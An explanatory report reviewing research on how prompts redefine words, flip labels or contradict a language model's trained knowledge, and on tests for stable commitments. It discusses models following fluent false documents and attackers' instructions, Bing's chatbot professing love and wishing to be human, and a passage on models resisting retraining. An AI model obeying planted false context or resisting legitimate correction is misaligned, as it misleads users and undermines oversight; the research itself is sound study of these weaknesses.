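# How far context can redefine a language model, and whether training gives it stable commitments

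## What does it mean for context to redefine a language model?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its output depends on numbers set during training and on the text it receives when it is used. People who build products on these models routinely use that text to direct them, for example by telling a model to answer in Spanish or giving it a contract to summarize. The model can follow these instructions without any change to those numbers. Text can also make a model depart from facts it learned or from rules its developer trained into it. How far text can do this, and whether training can limit it, are open questions.

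### Tokens, weights and context

A model handles text as tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words. For the Claude models, a token is about 3.5 English characters, according to the *Glossary* for developers from Anthropic, which makes Claude. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could follow. The software around it picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is, so the same text can lead to different answers.

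The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that turn the incoming tokens into those probabilities. Training compares the model's prediction with the token that actually came next and adjusts the weights to reduce the error (Millière, 2023, *The Alignment Problem in Context*). After that, the weights stay fixed unless someone trains the model further.

Context means all the text a model receives before it produces its next token, including instructions, examples, documents and earlier turns of the conversation. The context window is the maximum length of this text. Most current language models are transformers, which use an operation called attention to let earlier tokens affect the prediction of the next one.

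One can write a model's behaviour as a probability:

p(answer | question, context; weights)

In words, this is the probability that a model with these particular weights gives an answer, given the question and the text around it. The question is also part of the context, but writing it separately lets us keep it fixed while varying everything else. If the answer has several tokens, its probability is the product of each token's probability given all the text before it.

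In the formula, everything before the semicolon can change with each request, while the weights change only through training. Prior behaviour is what the model does on a question when nothing in the context bears on the answer. An override is a change from prior behaviour to behaviour requested or demonstrated in the context.

### From base model to assistant

Developers build an assistant in stages. The first, pre-training, teaches a model to predict text from a very large collection of documents. The resulting base model continues text, so it won't necessarily answer a question. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* gives the example of a base model that is asked for the capital of France and may continue with similar questions about Germany and Italy, because lists of such questions are common in its training data.

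Researchers found a way around this without further training. They format the text as a transcript, with a user's question followed by the assistant's label, and let the base model continue it. The most likely continuation is now an answer. Researchers made the first assistants of this sort through context alone. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, mention an early prompt that opened with fourteen finished conversations in which the assistant behaved helpfully. They point out that the model is still predicting text. The prompt has conditioned it, in the sense used in probability theory, so that a helpful reply is the most probable continuation.

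Post-training then moves much of that behaviour into the weights. One method trains the model on instructions paired with good responses. In another, reinforcement learning from human feedback, workers compare several of the model's responses to the same prompt. A second neural network learns from their choices to score any response, and the developer adjusts the language model's weights so that its responses score higher. In Millière's description, a base model spreads probability over many continuations of a delicate request, and post-training concentrates nearly all of it on a narrow range of acceptable ones. Post-training also gives the model a default persona, the character it displays through its manner, stated values and typical choices.

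Context still plays a large role. Companies usually place a system prompt, a block of instructions, before whatever the user types. In 2023, Millière recounts, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a newspaper columnist that it loved him and wished to be human. Microsoft then added lines to the system prompt, including "You must refuse to discuss life, existence, or sentience", and the chatbot's behavior became much more acceptable. Because the fix consisted of text in the prompt, it lasted as long as Microsoft kept that text there.

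### Why each conversation starts from the same place

Using a language model does not change its weights, so an ordinary model carries nothing over from one conversation to the next. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that most architectures also lack an editable long-term memory.

Even within a single conversation, continuity comes from outside the model. OpenAI's developer guide *Conversation state* calls each request for text "independent and stateless", so the developer's program continues an exchange by resending the earlier messages with the new one. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the same default for Claude. A newer option lets Anthropic's servers keep the conversation for a few minutes so that the developer doesn't have to resend it. This doesn't change the model's weights.

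A model receives its own earlier replies as text, just as it receives the user's words, and the Anthropic guide tells developers that they may write those replies themselves. The model has no private record of what it generated to check them against. An assistant turn that agrees with some claim can affect the next prediction, whoever wrote it.

### Two sources for one answer

The context in a prompt can conflict with what a model's weights encode from training. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a task, submitted to a public contest by Xudong Shen, that includes the prompt "Redefine π as 462. What is the first digit of π?" The model must choose between 3 and 4. The weights favour 3 because the pre-training text contains the usual value of π many times, but the correct answer under the prompt's definition is 4.

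The right answer here is 4, as McKenzie and colleagues state, because the user has stipulated a meaning and asked a question that depends on it. A model that kept answering 3 would also be of little use with a search engine, because it might keep giving an outdated answer even with newer information in its context. The model loses nothing by answering 4, since its weights don't change and its prior behaviour returns when the first sentence of the prompt is deleted.

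If the user had instead pasted in a web page claiming that mathematicians had measured π and found it to be 462, the context would have made a false claim about the world, and a good answer would stay with 3. By contrast, *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses a harmless example, an instruction to pretend that the official language of Austria is Tagalog. The words "pretend" and "redefine" indicate what sort of input the model has received, but much real text has no such label.

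It helps to have a measure of how strongly a context acts. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, define the persuasion score of a context c for a question q as

persuasion(c, q) = Σ p(a | c, q) · log [ p(a | c, q) / p(a | q) ]

where the sum runs over all possible answers a. The term p(a | q) is the baseline, the model's answer distribution averaged over contexts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the baseline gives 3 a probability of 99% and 4 a probability of 1%, and that the redefinition moves these to 10% and 90%. The score is then 0.9 · ln(90) + 0.1 · ln(0.101), or about 3.8 nats (the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms). A context that left the probabilities alone would score zero.

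Du and colleagues define a question's susceptibility as its average persuasion score over contexts, with each context weighted by its probability. Susceptibility ranges from zero, where context has no influence on the answer, to a maximum, where context completely determines it.

The persuasion score measures how much a context shifts the model's answers, but not in which direction, so a confusing passage that scattered the answers could score highly. Nguyen and colleagues therefore propose a score for how far a context moves the answers towards a chosen target, which is closer to what "override" means.

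### Why zero susceptibility is not the aim

A model with zero susceptibility on every question would give the same summary whatever document it received. Most of what people want from language models requires them to respond to their context. They do this through in-context learning, which means adapting to a task or pattern from the context alone, with no change to the weights.

The standard account comes from Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. Before then, good performance on a new language task typically meant fine-tuning, which is further training on thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples of that task. Brown and colleagues instead put a description of the task in the prompt, with or without demonstrations, a demonstration being an input shown together with its output. They called the setting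 zero-shot with no demonstrations, one-shot with one, and few-shot with more, typically 10 to 100, which was as many as GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens would hold. A few-shot prompt has the form

(x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂), …, (x_K, y_K), x

and the model must supply the y that belongs to the last x. If the pairs are English sentences with their French translations, the model should continue with a French sentence. If they are film reviews with ratings, it should continue with a rating. One set of weights serves for both, and nobody has to retrain anything in between. Brown and colleagues compared this with the way people switch between tasks after a brief instruction, and they thought language systems would need the same fluidity to be broadly useful.

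Researchers disagree about whether this counts as learning. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) presents it as an efficient way to activate knowledge from pre-training. Millière considers it genuine but transient learning. Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a new task from scratch or recognises one it met in training. This report need not settle the dispute, since on either view the context changes the model's behaviour without changing its weights.

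Millière, writing about the models of 2023, argues that the capacity that lets a model follow a user's instructions also lets it follow an attacker's. He therefore expects that developers cannot remove the vulnerability without severely damaging the model's usefulness. His argument depends on whether a model can tell input that should change its behaviour from input that should not. If it can do so reliably, the trade-off becomes much less severe.

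There are at least two proposals for where to draw that line. *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory* (Li, Rawat and colleagues, 2022) draws it by relevance. If the context entails an answer to the question, the model should give that answer, even if it contradicts the model's trained knowledge. If the context is empty or irrelevant, the model should answer as it would have without it. This works well for a trusted reference document but badly for a false one, because a false document can still be relevant. Li and colleagues recognized this problem and suggested ranking sources by trust as a later extension.

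OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains the document in which the company sets out how its models should behave. Under this document, how much context should change a model's behaviour depends on the behaviour and on the authority of whoever is asking. Users and developers cannot override a small set of hard rules, most of which are prohibitions. A larger set of defaults can be changed on request. For example, a user who asks for a roast should generally get one, despite a default against abuse. Some defaults, such as truthfulness and objectivity, should change only on explicit instruction, not merely because of the mood of a conversation.

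### Four tests of a stable commitment

A disposition, such as one not to deceive the user, is a stable commitment if it passes four tests. The tests concern what a model does, and calling a disposition a commitment does not imply that the model has an inner life. Millière likewise treats the whole alignment problem in terms of behaviour.

A disposition is persistent if the model still has it when the context is empty. Honesty that depends on a line in the system prompt is not persistent, because it disappears when the line is removed. The restraint that Microsoft wrote into Bing's prompt would have failed this test for the same reason.

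To test resistance, we give the model context that pushes it away from honesty, such as an order to lie, an argument that lying is kind in this case, or earlier replies in which the assistant has already lied. A model may resist one of these but not another, or resist for ten turns and fail at the hundredth. A claim of resistance therefore means little unless it specifies the kind and amount of context tested.

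Breadth means that what a model learned in training carries over to situations unlike those it was trained on. A model that learned honesty from chat conversations should also report truthfully, when working as a programming agent, that its code failed. Without breadth, its honesty would be a habit limited to chat.

Selectivity is the requirement that legitimate input still changes what the model does. The honest model should write a villain's lies when a novelist asks for them, and it should drop a mistaken belief when someone shows it good evidence. Without this test, a model could do well on the other three just by being rigid. For example, a model that always gave 3 as the first digit of π, even after the context redefined π, would persist and resist very well, but it would be wrongly ignoring legitimate input.

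The four behavioural tests have precedents. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses three criteria to define the depth of a belief that researchers have implanted in a model. The first two correspond closely to breadth and resistance: generality, meaning the belief's use in tasks only indirectly related to it, and robustness to self-scrutiny and direct challenge. The third is whether the model's internal representation of the implanted claim resembles its representations of true statements. This can help explain why a disposition holds or fails, though a model could pass all four behavioural tests whatever its internal representations looked like. Li and colleagues' rule for relevant and irrelevant context covers much of selectivity, and their case of the empty context matches persistence.

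### Resistance to training is a separate property

None of the four tests measures whether a disposition would survive further training. Contrary context changes what comes before the semicolon in the formula but not the weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so any later test is in effect a test of a different model. How well a disposition withstands contrary context therefore doesn't show how well it would withstand fine-tuning, or the reverse. A model might keep a disposition against every argument a user can devise and still lose it after brief fine-tuning. Marks and colleagues discuss how fine-tuning on a narrow task can alter an assistant's character well beyond that task.

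Developers also want different things in the two cases. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a long statement of how the model should act and why, Claude should treat a growing conviction that it would be good to help one party gain outsized power as a strong sign that someone has manipulated or compromised it. Yet it should support Anthropic's ability to oversee and correct it through legitimate channels, because training may have left it with flawed values that it cannot detect. A model that resisted retraining as firmly as it resisted a manipulative user would preserve those flaws too.

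## Can a prompt change what a word or label means to the model?

The question about π and 462 belongs to a set of 1,244 items called Redefine, which was one of the eleven winners in McKenzie and colleagues' contest to find tasks that language models do worse on as they get larger. Each item redefines a common word or symbol and offers two answers, one that fits the new meaning and one that fits the usual meaning, so guessing gets half of them right. Crowd workers who checked a sample agreed with the intended answer every time.

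### The Redefine task in 2023 and 2026

The models of 2023 did have trouble. McKenzie and colleagues tested several model families, each made up of similarly built models of different sizes. In every family, the smallest model scored above chance and the largest scored lower. In over half of the families, including Google's PaLM and DeepMind's Chinchilla, the largest model scored at or below chance.

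McKenzie and colleagues attribute this to pre-training. A larger model fits its training text more closely, so it predicts the usual value of π more strongly, and one line in the prompt does less to change that. Two other winning tasks fit the same explanation. In one, the model had to repeat a sentence that contained a small mistake, and larger models more often corrected it. In the other, the prompt asked for a quote ending in "heavy" and began "Absence makes the heart grow", and larger models more often finished with "fonder". Training models to follow instructions did not reliably fix this. On the repetition task, performance fell more steeply with size in two series that had received further training on human ratings.

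In *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (November 2026), Wu and Xiao tested three newer models on all 1,244 items. OpenAI's GPT-6-astra followed the stated meaning on 99.8% of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra on 95.0%, and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash on 63.0%. When Wu and Xiao deleted the one-line redefinitions, both OpenAI models used the usual meaning on about 98% of the items, which shows that the redefinitions had almost completely displaced the usual meanings in those two models.

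The old trend therefore didn't continue into these two models. We can't tell why from the rerun, because they differ from the 2023 models in size, training data and post-training all at once. Not every recent model can do the task reliably. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, released in September 2026, got more than a third of the items wrong.

### When the definition is missing

Real documents often define a term once and then rely on that definition for many pages. Wu and Xiao describe a distribution agreement that defines "Trademarks" as only the names listed in an exhibit. A later clause requires the distributor to tell the manufacturer when someone uses the Trademarks without permission. When asked whether this duty covers a confusingly similar name that isn't on the list, GPT-5.6-terra answered incorrectly when given only the clause and correctly when also given the definition.

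Wu and Xiao invented the vocabulary of a trading desk and a restaurant group to study such errors in a controlled setting. The terms included common words with new meanings, made-up words, and common words with their usual meanings. They wrote four-option multiple-choice questions and withheld the definitions. The error rates on the 456 questions that both models answered were as follows:

| Type of term | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-6-astra |
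|---|---|---|
| Common word, redefined | 44.2% | 36.5% |
| Invented word | 25.3% | 12.7% |
| Common word, usual meaning | 14.8% | 4.2% |

Both models made more errors on familiar words with a hidden new meaning than on invented words. Wu and Xiao think the models fall back on the familiar meaning, which looks adequate but is wrong. An invented word has no usual meaning to mislead the model, so the model has to infer one from the surrounding passage. The order of the three rows fits this explanation.

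These errors are hard to detect from the model's output. DeepSeek V4 Flash made 168 errors on redefined words in a larger set of questions. Wu and Xiao then asked it each question ten more times, with some randomness in its answers, and for 110 of those errors most of the new answers were still wrong. The model's stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones slightly worse than chance.

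Asking the model to explain the term first doesn't solve the problem, because the explanation comes from the same weights. Across 761 questions, DeepSeek's own explanations corrected 86 wrong answers but made 79 right ones wrong. The real definitions corrected 209 and made 6 wrong. Some of that gain may come from questions that share wording with the definition, but on 180 questions without such overlap, the real definition raised accuracy from 61.7% to 91.1%, while the model's own explanation lowered it to 54.4%.

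Contracts were harder. Supplying the definition raised GPT-5.6-terra's accuracy only from 78.7% to 84.0%, and it turned 83 correct answers into wrong ones. Some contract definitions refer to other parts of the document, and a model drafted the answer keys, some of which were faulty. One of the researchers checked 27 questions, most of them chosen because two other models had disagreed about the answer, and found that 14 were invalid or unsupported by the source. The ordering in the table has better support because two checking models confirmed the key on 18 of 20 sampled questions from the invented vocabulary.

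### One later sentence can undo a redefinition

In Redefine, the question comes right after the new definition. In a longer text, other sentences will use the same words, perhaps in their old sense. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (Goworek and Dubossarsky, 2026) tests the effect of one such sentence. It uses all 870 ordered pairs of 30 English words, since making "letter" mean mouse is a different instruction from making "mouse" mean letter. It tests only one model, Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

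Goworek and Dubossarsky told the model to interpret one word as if it were another, gave it an unfinished sentence, and recorded the probability of each of the two words coming next. In their example, "letter" means "mouse" and the sentence is "The cat chased the tiny gray ___". Averaged over all 870 word pairs, the instruction raised the probability of the redefined word ("letter" in the example) from 0% to 59% and lowered that of the word whose meaning it took ("mouse") from 18% to 2%.

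The opposite instruction, that "mouse" means letter, gives no reason to change the ending of the cat sentence, and "mouse" remains the preferred word. Both words become somewhat more likely, probably because the prompt has just mentioned them.

Goworek and Dubossarsky then added a sentence between the instruction and the cat sentence, without saying it was related to either. The added sentence was either "The mouse eats crumbs" or the odd "The letter eats crumbs". Combined with the two instructions, this gave four conditions.

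| Instruction | Later sentence | Effect on the completion |
|---|---|---|
| "letter" means mouse | The letter eats crumbs. | Almost none; "letter" stays ahead |
| "letter" means mouse | The mouse eats crumbs. | Reversed; "mouse" overtakes "letter" |
| "mouse" means letter | The letter eats crumbs. | Reversed; "letter" overtakes "mouse" |
| "mouse" means letter | The mouse eats crumbs. | Weakened; "mouse" falls but stays ahead |

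In the top row, the sentence uses "letter" for the animal, as instructed, and little changes. In the second row, the sentence calls the animal a "mouse" although the instruction had assigned it the word "letter", and the model goes back to "mouse". In the third row, the instruction says that "mouse" means letter, but the sentence uses "letter" for something that eats crumbs. The model then ends the cat sentence with "letter", almost as if the prompt had contained the opposite instruction.

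The effect in the bottom row is the hardest of the four to explain and the least robust. Goworek and Dubossarsky suggest that keeping the ordinary use of "mouse" in one sentence makes the word's link to the new meaning less specific. They repeated the experiment on 56 pairs with other wordings. When the redefinition applied "for the rest of this conversation", the weakening disappeared, but both reversals remained.

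Goworek and Dubossarsky conclude that the model treats a redefinition as evidence that later usage can revise, not as a fixed rule. A simpler explanation is that language models are known to favour words that have recently appeared, and in all four conditions the word that ends up ahead is the one in the later sentence. Goworek and Dubossarsky accept that their results don't rule this out. However, recency can't fully explain the results, because the later sentence had almost no effect when there was no instruction. "The letter eats crumbs" on its own even made "mouse" about five percentage points more likely.

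Another problem is that the instruction tells the model how to read a word, while the test measures which word it writes. A person told to read "letter" as mouse might reasonably keep writing "mouse". The experiment still shows that one unmarked sentence can reverse an explicit instruction's effect on this model's output. Earlier work on conflicts between instructions and examples used repeated contrary demonstrations to get such a reversal.

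### Flipped labels and model size

A prompt can also redefine a word without defining it explicitly, by using it consistently in a new way. Researchers test this with classification tasks, where the redefined words are the labels. Suppose a few-shot prompt contains film reviews with the labels swapped, so that every enthusiastic review is labelled "negative" and every unfavourable one "positive". A model that learns the labels from the examples should call the next enthusiastic review "negative", while a model that relies on their ordinary meaning will call it "positive".

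In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023), Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues ran this test on models from OpenAI and Google, using six tasks with two labels each and 16 demonstrations per label. They scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that ignored the swap would keep its usual accuracy, one that answered at random would score 50%, and one that adopted the swap would score well below 50%.

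Small models' accuracy stayed roughly flat and rarely dropped below 50%, but the largest models' accuracy fell. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 went from 90.3% with correct demonstrations to 22.5% with all the labels flipped. Because there were only two labels, every wrong answer matched the flipped label, so the model followed the flipped labels about 77% of the time. If it had followed them as reliably as it had the correct ones, its accuracy would have fallen to 9.7%. The original GPT-3 models fell no lower than chance, even at 175 billion parameters. The flipped examples stopped them from relying on the labels' usual meaning but didn't get them to adopt the new one.

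These findings seem to conflict with Redefine, where larger models did worse at setting aside a usual meaning. The largest version of PaLM scored at or below chance on Redefine, yet with flipped demonstrations PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%, which means it mostly followed them. The most likely reason is the amount of evidence in the prompt, since Redefine states a new meaning once and Wei and colleagues demonstrated theirs 32 times. Larger models may be both more inclined to keep usual meanings and better at picking up a pattern from examples, and which tendency has more effect would then depend on the prompt. Neither study varied the two together, so this remains a conjecture.

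Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar". Because these words are unrelated to the task, the model has no usual meaning to overcome and can succeed only by learning from the examples. Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones. On one task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion parameters were near chance, while the 540-billion-parameter model was well above it. Small models' failure to adopt redefined labels is therefore partly due to a weaker ability to learn any new labelling from a prompt.

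Instruction tuning is post-training on tasks phrased as instructions. Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version of PaLM, did better than PaLM when the labels were "foo" and "bar", by 9.6 percentage points at the smallest size. But no Flan-PaLM model, not even the largest, scored below chance on flipped labels, as a model that followed them would. Wei and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning improved learning from examples but strengthened reliance on the labels' ordinary meanings even more.

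In a follow-up the same year, *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Jerry Wei, Le Hou and colleagues tried to correct this through training. They fine-tuned models on few-shot prompts in which arbitrary symbols replaced the natural labels. Because the symbols had no meaning of their own, a model could reduce its errors only by working out from the examples what each one stood for. The tuned models became better at following flipped labels. Training therefore partly determines how easily a prompt can redefine a label, and developers can make this easier or harder.

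### A measure that can only be zero

Most of these models are now old, and many people run much smaller open models on their own hardware. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) tested eight of these smaller models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, on eight classification tasks. He concludes that demonstrations cannot override the meaning of a label in models of this size. His main evidence is that a measure he calls the semantic override rate was exactly zero for every model and task.

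The definition of the rate makes this result uninformative. Let y\* be the true label of an input, and let φ be the rule that swaps the labels in the demonstrations. The rate is the probability that the model's answer f satisfies both conditions at once:

f = y\* and f = φ(y\*)

For a review that is truly positive, the answer would have to be "positive" to meet the left-hand condition and "negative" to meet the right-hand one, so no answer can meet both. The same holds for the tasks with three or four labels, where φ moves every label on to the next, so φ(y\*) never equals y\*. A model that adopted the flipped labels perfectly would score zero, as would a model that ignored them entirely.

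The informative figure is how often the model's answer matches the flipped label. After eight flipped demonstrations, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct matched it 51.6% of the time on one collection of film reviews and 52.6% on another. Chance is 50% with two labels, so the model had not learned the reversed labelling.

But the flipped demonstrations did change the model's behaviour. On one of the collections, its accuracy was 90.4% without demonstrations, and fell to 86.6%, 76.4%, 68.6% and 47.4% with one, two, four and eight flipped ones. Its answers would have matched the flipped labels less than 10% of the time without demonstrations, and matched them more than half the time with eight. Accuracy was still falling quickly when the experiment stopped at eight examples, a quarter of the number that Wei and colleagues had used.

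Some of the other models followed the flipped labels more often. On the same reviews, the base version of the Llama model had an accuracy of 37.4% after eight flipped demonstrations, so 62.6% of its answers agreed with the flipped labels. Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google, still had an accuracy of 81.6%. These results vary too much to support a single conclusion about small models. The instruction-tuned Llama model was harder to flip than the base version, which is consistent with Wei and colleagues' finding that instruction tuning made labels harder to flip in PaLM. Eight demonstrations, the most this study tried, were not enough to make any of these models flip their labels reliably, but this does not show that small models cannot do so.

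### Meanings that a model forms but may not use

All of these experiments look at a model's outputs, but researchers can also examine its internal computations. As a model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state or representation, for every token at every layer. Words with related meanings tend to have similar representations, so if a prompt really changes what a word means to the model, the change might show up in the word's representation.

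Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, tested whether a prompt can change what a word means to a model. They assigned ordinary words to the points of a grid, regardless of meaning. Then they took a random walk across the grid, moving to a neighbouring point at each step, and wrote down the word at each stop. The prompt contained only this sequence of words. It never showed the grid, but words that were neighbours on the grid repeatedly appeared next to each other.

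They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B and tracked a quantity called Dirichlet energy:

E = Σ A(i, j) · ‖h(i) − h(j)‖²

Here h(i) is the representation of word i, and A(i, j) is 1 if words i and j are neighbours on the grid and 0 if they aren't. The sum is small when neighbouring words have similar representations. Researchers divide it by the same sum over all pairs of words, to rule out the possibility that all the representations have just moved closer together. With enough context, this ratio fell. The model's representations had shifted away from the words' ordinary meanings and towards the structure of the grid.

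This looks like a thorough redefinition from usage alone. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can use it. They confirmed the effect in four open models, three from Google's Gemma 3 family and OLMo-2-13B, and then had the models continue the walk. When the walk was in the model's own unfinished reply, so that the next word followed directly, the models reliably named a valid neighbour. When the same walk was in the user's message and the model had to begin a new reply, the few tokens in between were enough to make the models fail often, although the representations were at least as good.

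In a second test, the models had to do more than continue the sequence. After the walk, the prompt gave several examples of a hidden rule, such as pairing each word with the one two steps below it on the grid, and the model had to apply the rule to a new word. On a grid of 16 words, the open models reached about 40% accuracy, compared with about 6% for blind guessing, so they were using some information from the prompt. They did worse on most other versions of the task. When Lepori and colleagues explicitly gave the position of every word, accuracy rose sharply, and some models exceeded 75% on the small grid. The models could therefore learn the rule but had difficulty using a layout they had to infer.

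Models that write out their reasoning before answering did better, but not consistently. Lepori and colleagues tested GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and two Gemini 2.5 models, all from 2025. Some did fairly well when the words lay along a line, but all did badly on grids. When the prompt stated the layout, the Gemini models made almost no mistakes. Nobody could inspect these models' hidden states, so it isn't known whether they formed the grid internally but failed to use it, or never formed it.

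Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues found a partial remedy that needs no training, described in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (September 2026). They put up to 32 solved problems of the same kind in the prompt before the actual problem. Each had its own random walk with the words in different places, so the model couldn't copy an answer from one to the next. Accuracy improved on nine models from seven families. It improved even when the solved problems used grids of a different shape. Lepori and colleagues had also tried adding solved problems, without success, but they used at most three and left the words in the same places.

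Matsutani and colleagues then examined three base models from the Qwen3 family to see what the solved problems had changed. They trained probes, simple formulas for predicting from the hidden states which words are neighbours, separately on prompts with and without solved problems. The probes worked about equally well on both kinds of prompt, so the models had formed the grid in both cases. But a probe trained on prompts with solved problems failed on prompts without them, because the solved problems had shifted the same information into directions nearly at right angles to the original ones.

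To test whether the model used this information, Matsutani and colleagues erased it from the hidden states and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell. As a control, they erased an equally large but unrelated part. The extra drop from erasing the grid rather than the unrelated part was larger when the prompt contained solved problems, which is good evidence that the model relied on the grid more in that case, though still only partly. The researchers also warn that some of the improvement comes from shortcuts, such as ruling out words that cannot be the answer.

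## When a document contradicts what the model learned, which one wins?

Unlike a redefinition, a document usually contains claims about the world, which may be false or newer than the model's training. A knowledge conflict occurs when the context contradicts a fact the model learned in training. Such conflicts are common in retrieval-augmented generation, where software searches the web or a company's files and adds what it finds to the prompt. Early studies produced seemingly contradictory results on whether models follow the context or their training.

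### Why early studies disagreed

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took passages that answered a question and swapped the answer for another name. They gave the altered passages to versions of Google's T5 fine-tuned to answer questions from a passage. One altered passage said the United States declared war on Taiwan in April 1917, but the model still answered "Germany" when asked whom the US fought in the First World War. The models kept the original answer up to 20% of the time after training on one set of questions and up to 75% after training on another. Larger models kept it more often.

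Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, got nearly the opposite result with ChatGPT, GPT-4 and six other models. They first collected each model's answers, right or wrong, without any document and kept those it gave consistently. Then they had ChatGPT write a fluent passage supporting a different answer. One passage described Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France. When the prompt contained two passages against the trained answer and none for it, ChatGPT kept that answer in only 3.7% of the replies that chose a side, and GPT-4 in 8.9%.

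Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, summarizes the contrast by saying that models kept the trained answer 47% of the time in the 2021 study and followed the document 96% of the time in the 2023 study. The 96% matches ChatGPT's result. The 47% is harder to match to a specific result because the rates that Longpre and colleagues report vary so much with training data and model size.

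The main difference is in the documents. Xie and colleagues also tested their own models with swapped names, as in a sentence that calls London the capital of the USA and home of the Washington Monument. The same models that had followed fluent passages now mostly gave the answers they had learned in training. Swapping one name makes the passage incoherent because the rest of it still fits the original answer.

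The instructions in the prompt matter too. Xie and colleagues told the models to answer from the evidence provided, so a model that followed a false passage was also following the prompt. Their results therefore don't show that the models would accept any fluent falsehood.

### Three kinds of conflict

Jeripity Venkata argues that researchers have been comparing three different situations. When the context contains a single document, the document's coherence matters most. When the context also contains the model's own answer, how well the model learned the fact matters most. When the prompt says which source to use, that instruction outweighs everything else. On this account, the 2021 and 2023 studies both measured the first situation, and they disagreed because their documents differed in coherence.

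To test the account, Jeripity Venkata took 450 questions from PopQA, a set of factual questions, and divided them into three equal groups by monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page. Each question came with one false sentence, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter." (The director was Gus Trikonis.) In one condition, the prompt contained only the false sentence and the question. In another, the conversation began with the question and the model's own answer, and the user then reported that a new source disagreed. In a further test on 100 questions, Jeripity Venkata told the model to use its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors.

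The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the false sentence.

| Model | Sentence alone | After own answer, all questions | After own answer, least-known third | After own answer, best-known third | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 95.3 | 71.7 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 94.6 | 71.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 96.0 | 94.5 | 11.8 |
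| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 84.6 | 53.8 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 64.4 | 43.4 | 70.8 |

Most of the models were more resistant to a contradicting document when they had already given an answer, especially on well-known facts. Even so, GPT-5.5 gave up its answer on 71.0% of the best-known third of facts. (The paper's safety discussion gives this figure as 94.6%, but that is the rate for the least-known third.) DeepSeek's low rate after giving its own answer is partly due to hedging, since about a quarter of those replies chose neither side.

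The instruction in the prompt had the largest effect. When instructed to use only the document, all five models followed the false sentence essentially every time. When instructed to use their own knowledge, the three proprietary models nearly always did so, while Llama and DeepSeek still followed the document at least half the time.

How the model's earlier answer entered the context also mattered. When a single user message said "You said" and quoted the answer, GPT-5.5 still followed the false sentence 98.2% of the time. When the answer appeared as an earlier assistant turn, the rate fell to 84.0%. Jeripity Venkata concludes that the earlier answer really competes with the false sentence only when it appears as an assistant turn. But only the prompt with the assistant turn announced that a new source disagreed, and this warning may account for some of the drop.

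The study has one author, and each document is a single invented sentence. A model can reasonably read a lone sentence before a question as a premise, like the redefinition of π, so following it isn't always a mistake. Without a document, the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so many of the "trained answers" were wrong guesses. Such guesses were probably more common for obscure facts, and the analysis of how well known a fact is doesn't control for this. The study also never varied the coherence of the documents, so its explanation of the old disagreement relies on the earlier work.

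### How well the account holds up

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller tested the effect of coherence on 31 open models in *Memory vs. Context?* (September 2026). They compared a bare false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London", with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens elaborating the same kind of claim. The passage made every model more likely to give the false answer, with a median increase of 19 percentage points.

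A longer passage might work just by being longer, so they also put unrelated prose about plant cells between the false statement and the question. In the larger Pythia models, an older family from the research group EleutherAI, this had a similar effect to the fluent passage. In one of them, false answers rose from 29% to 93%. In newer families, the unrelated prose often made the trained answer more likely. Length alone therefore can't explain why the fluent passages worked on all the models.

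The same experiments weaken the claim about well-known facts. In 17 of the 31 models, the trained answer clearly held up better for countries that people write about often. The effect disappeared in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that models trained on very large amounts of text may store even rare facts firmly, though they only had an approximate measure of how often a country appears in the training data.

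Small changes in wording also had large effects. How often Qwen3-14B gave the trained answer changed by 95 percentage points when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of" and the country's name instead of a plain question. A rate measured with one prompt may therefore be a poor guide to how the model behaves with another.

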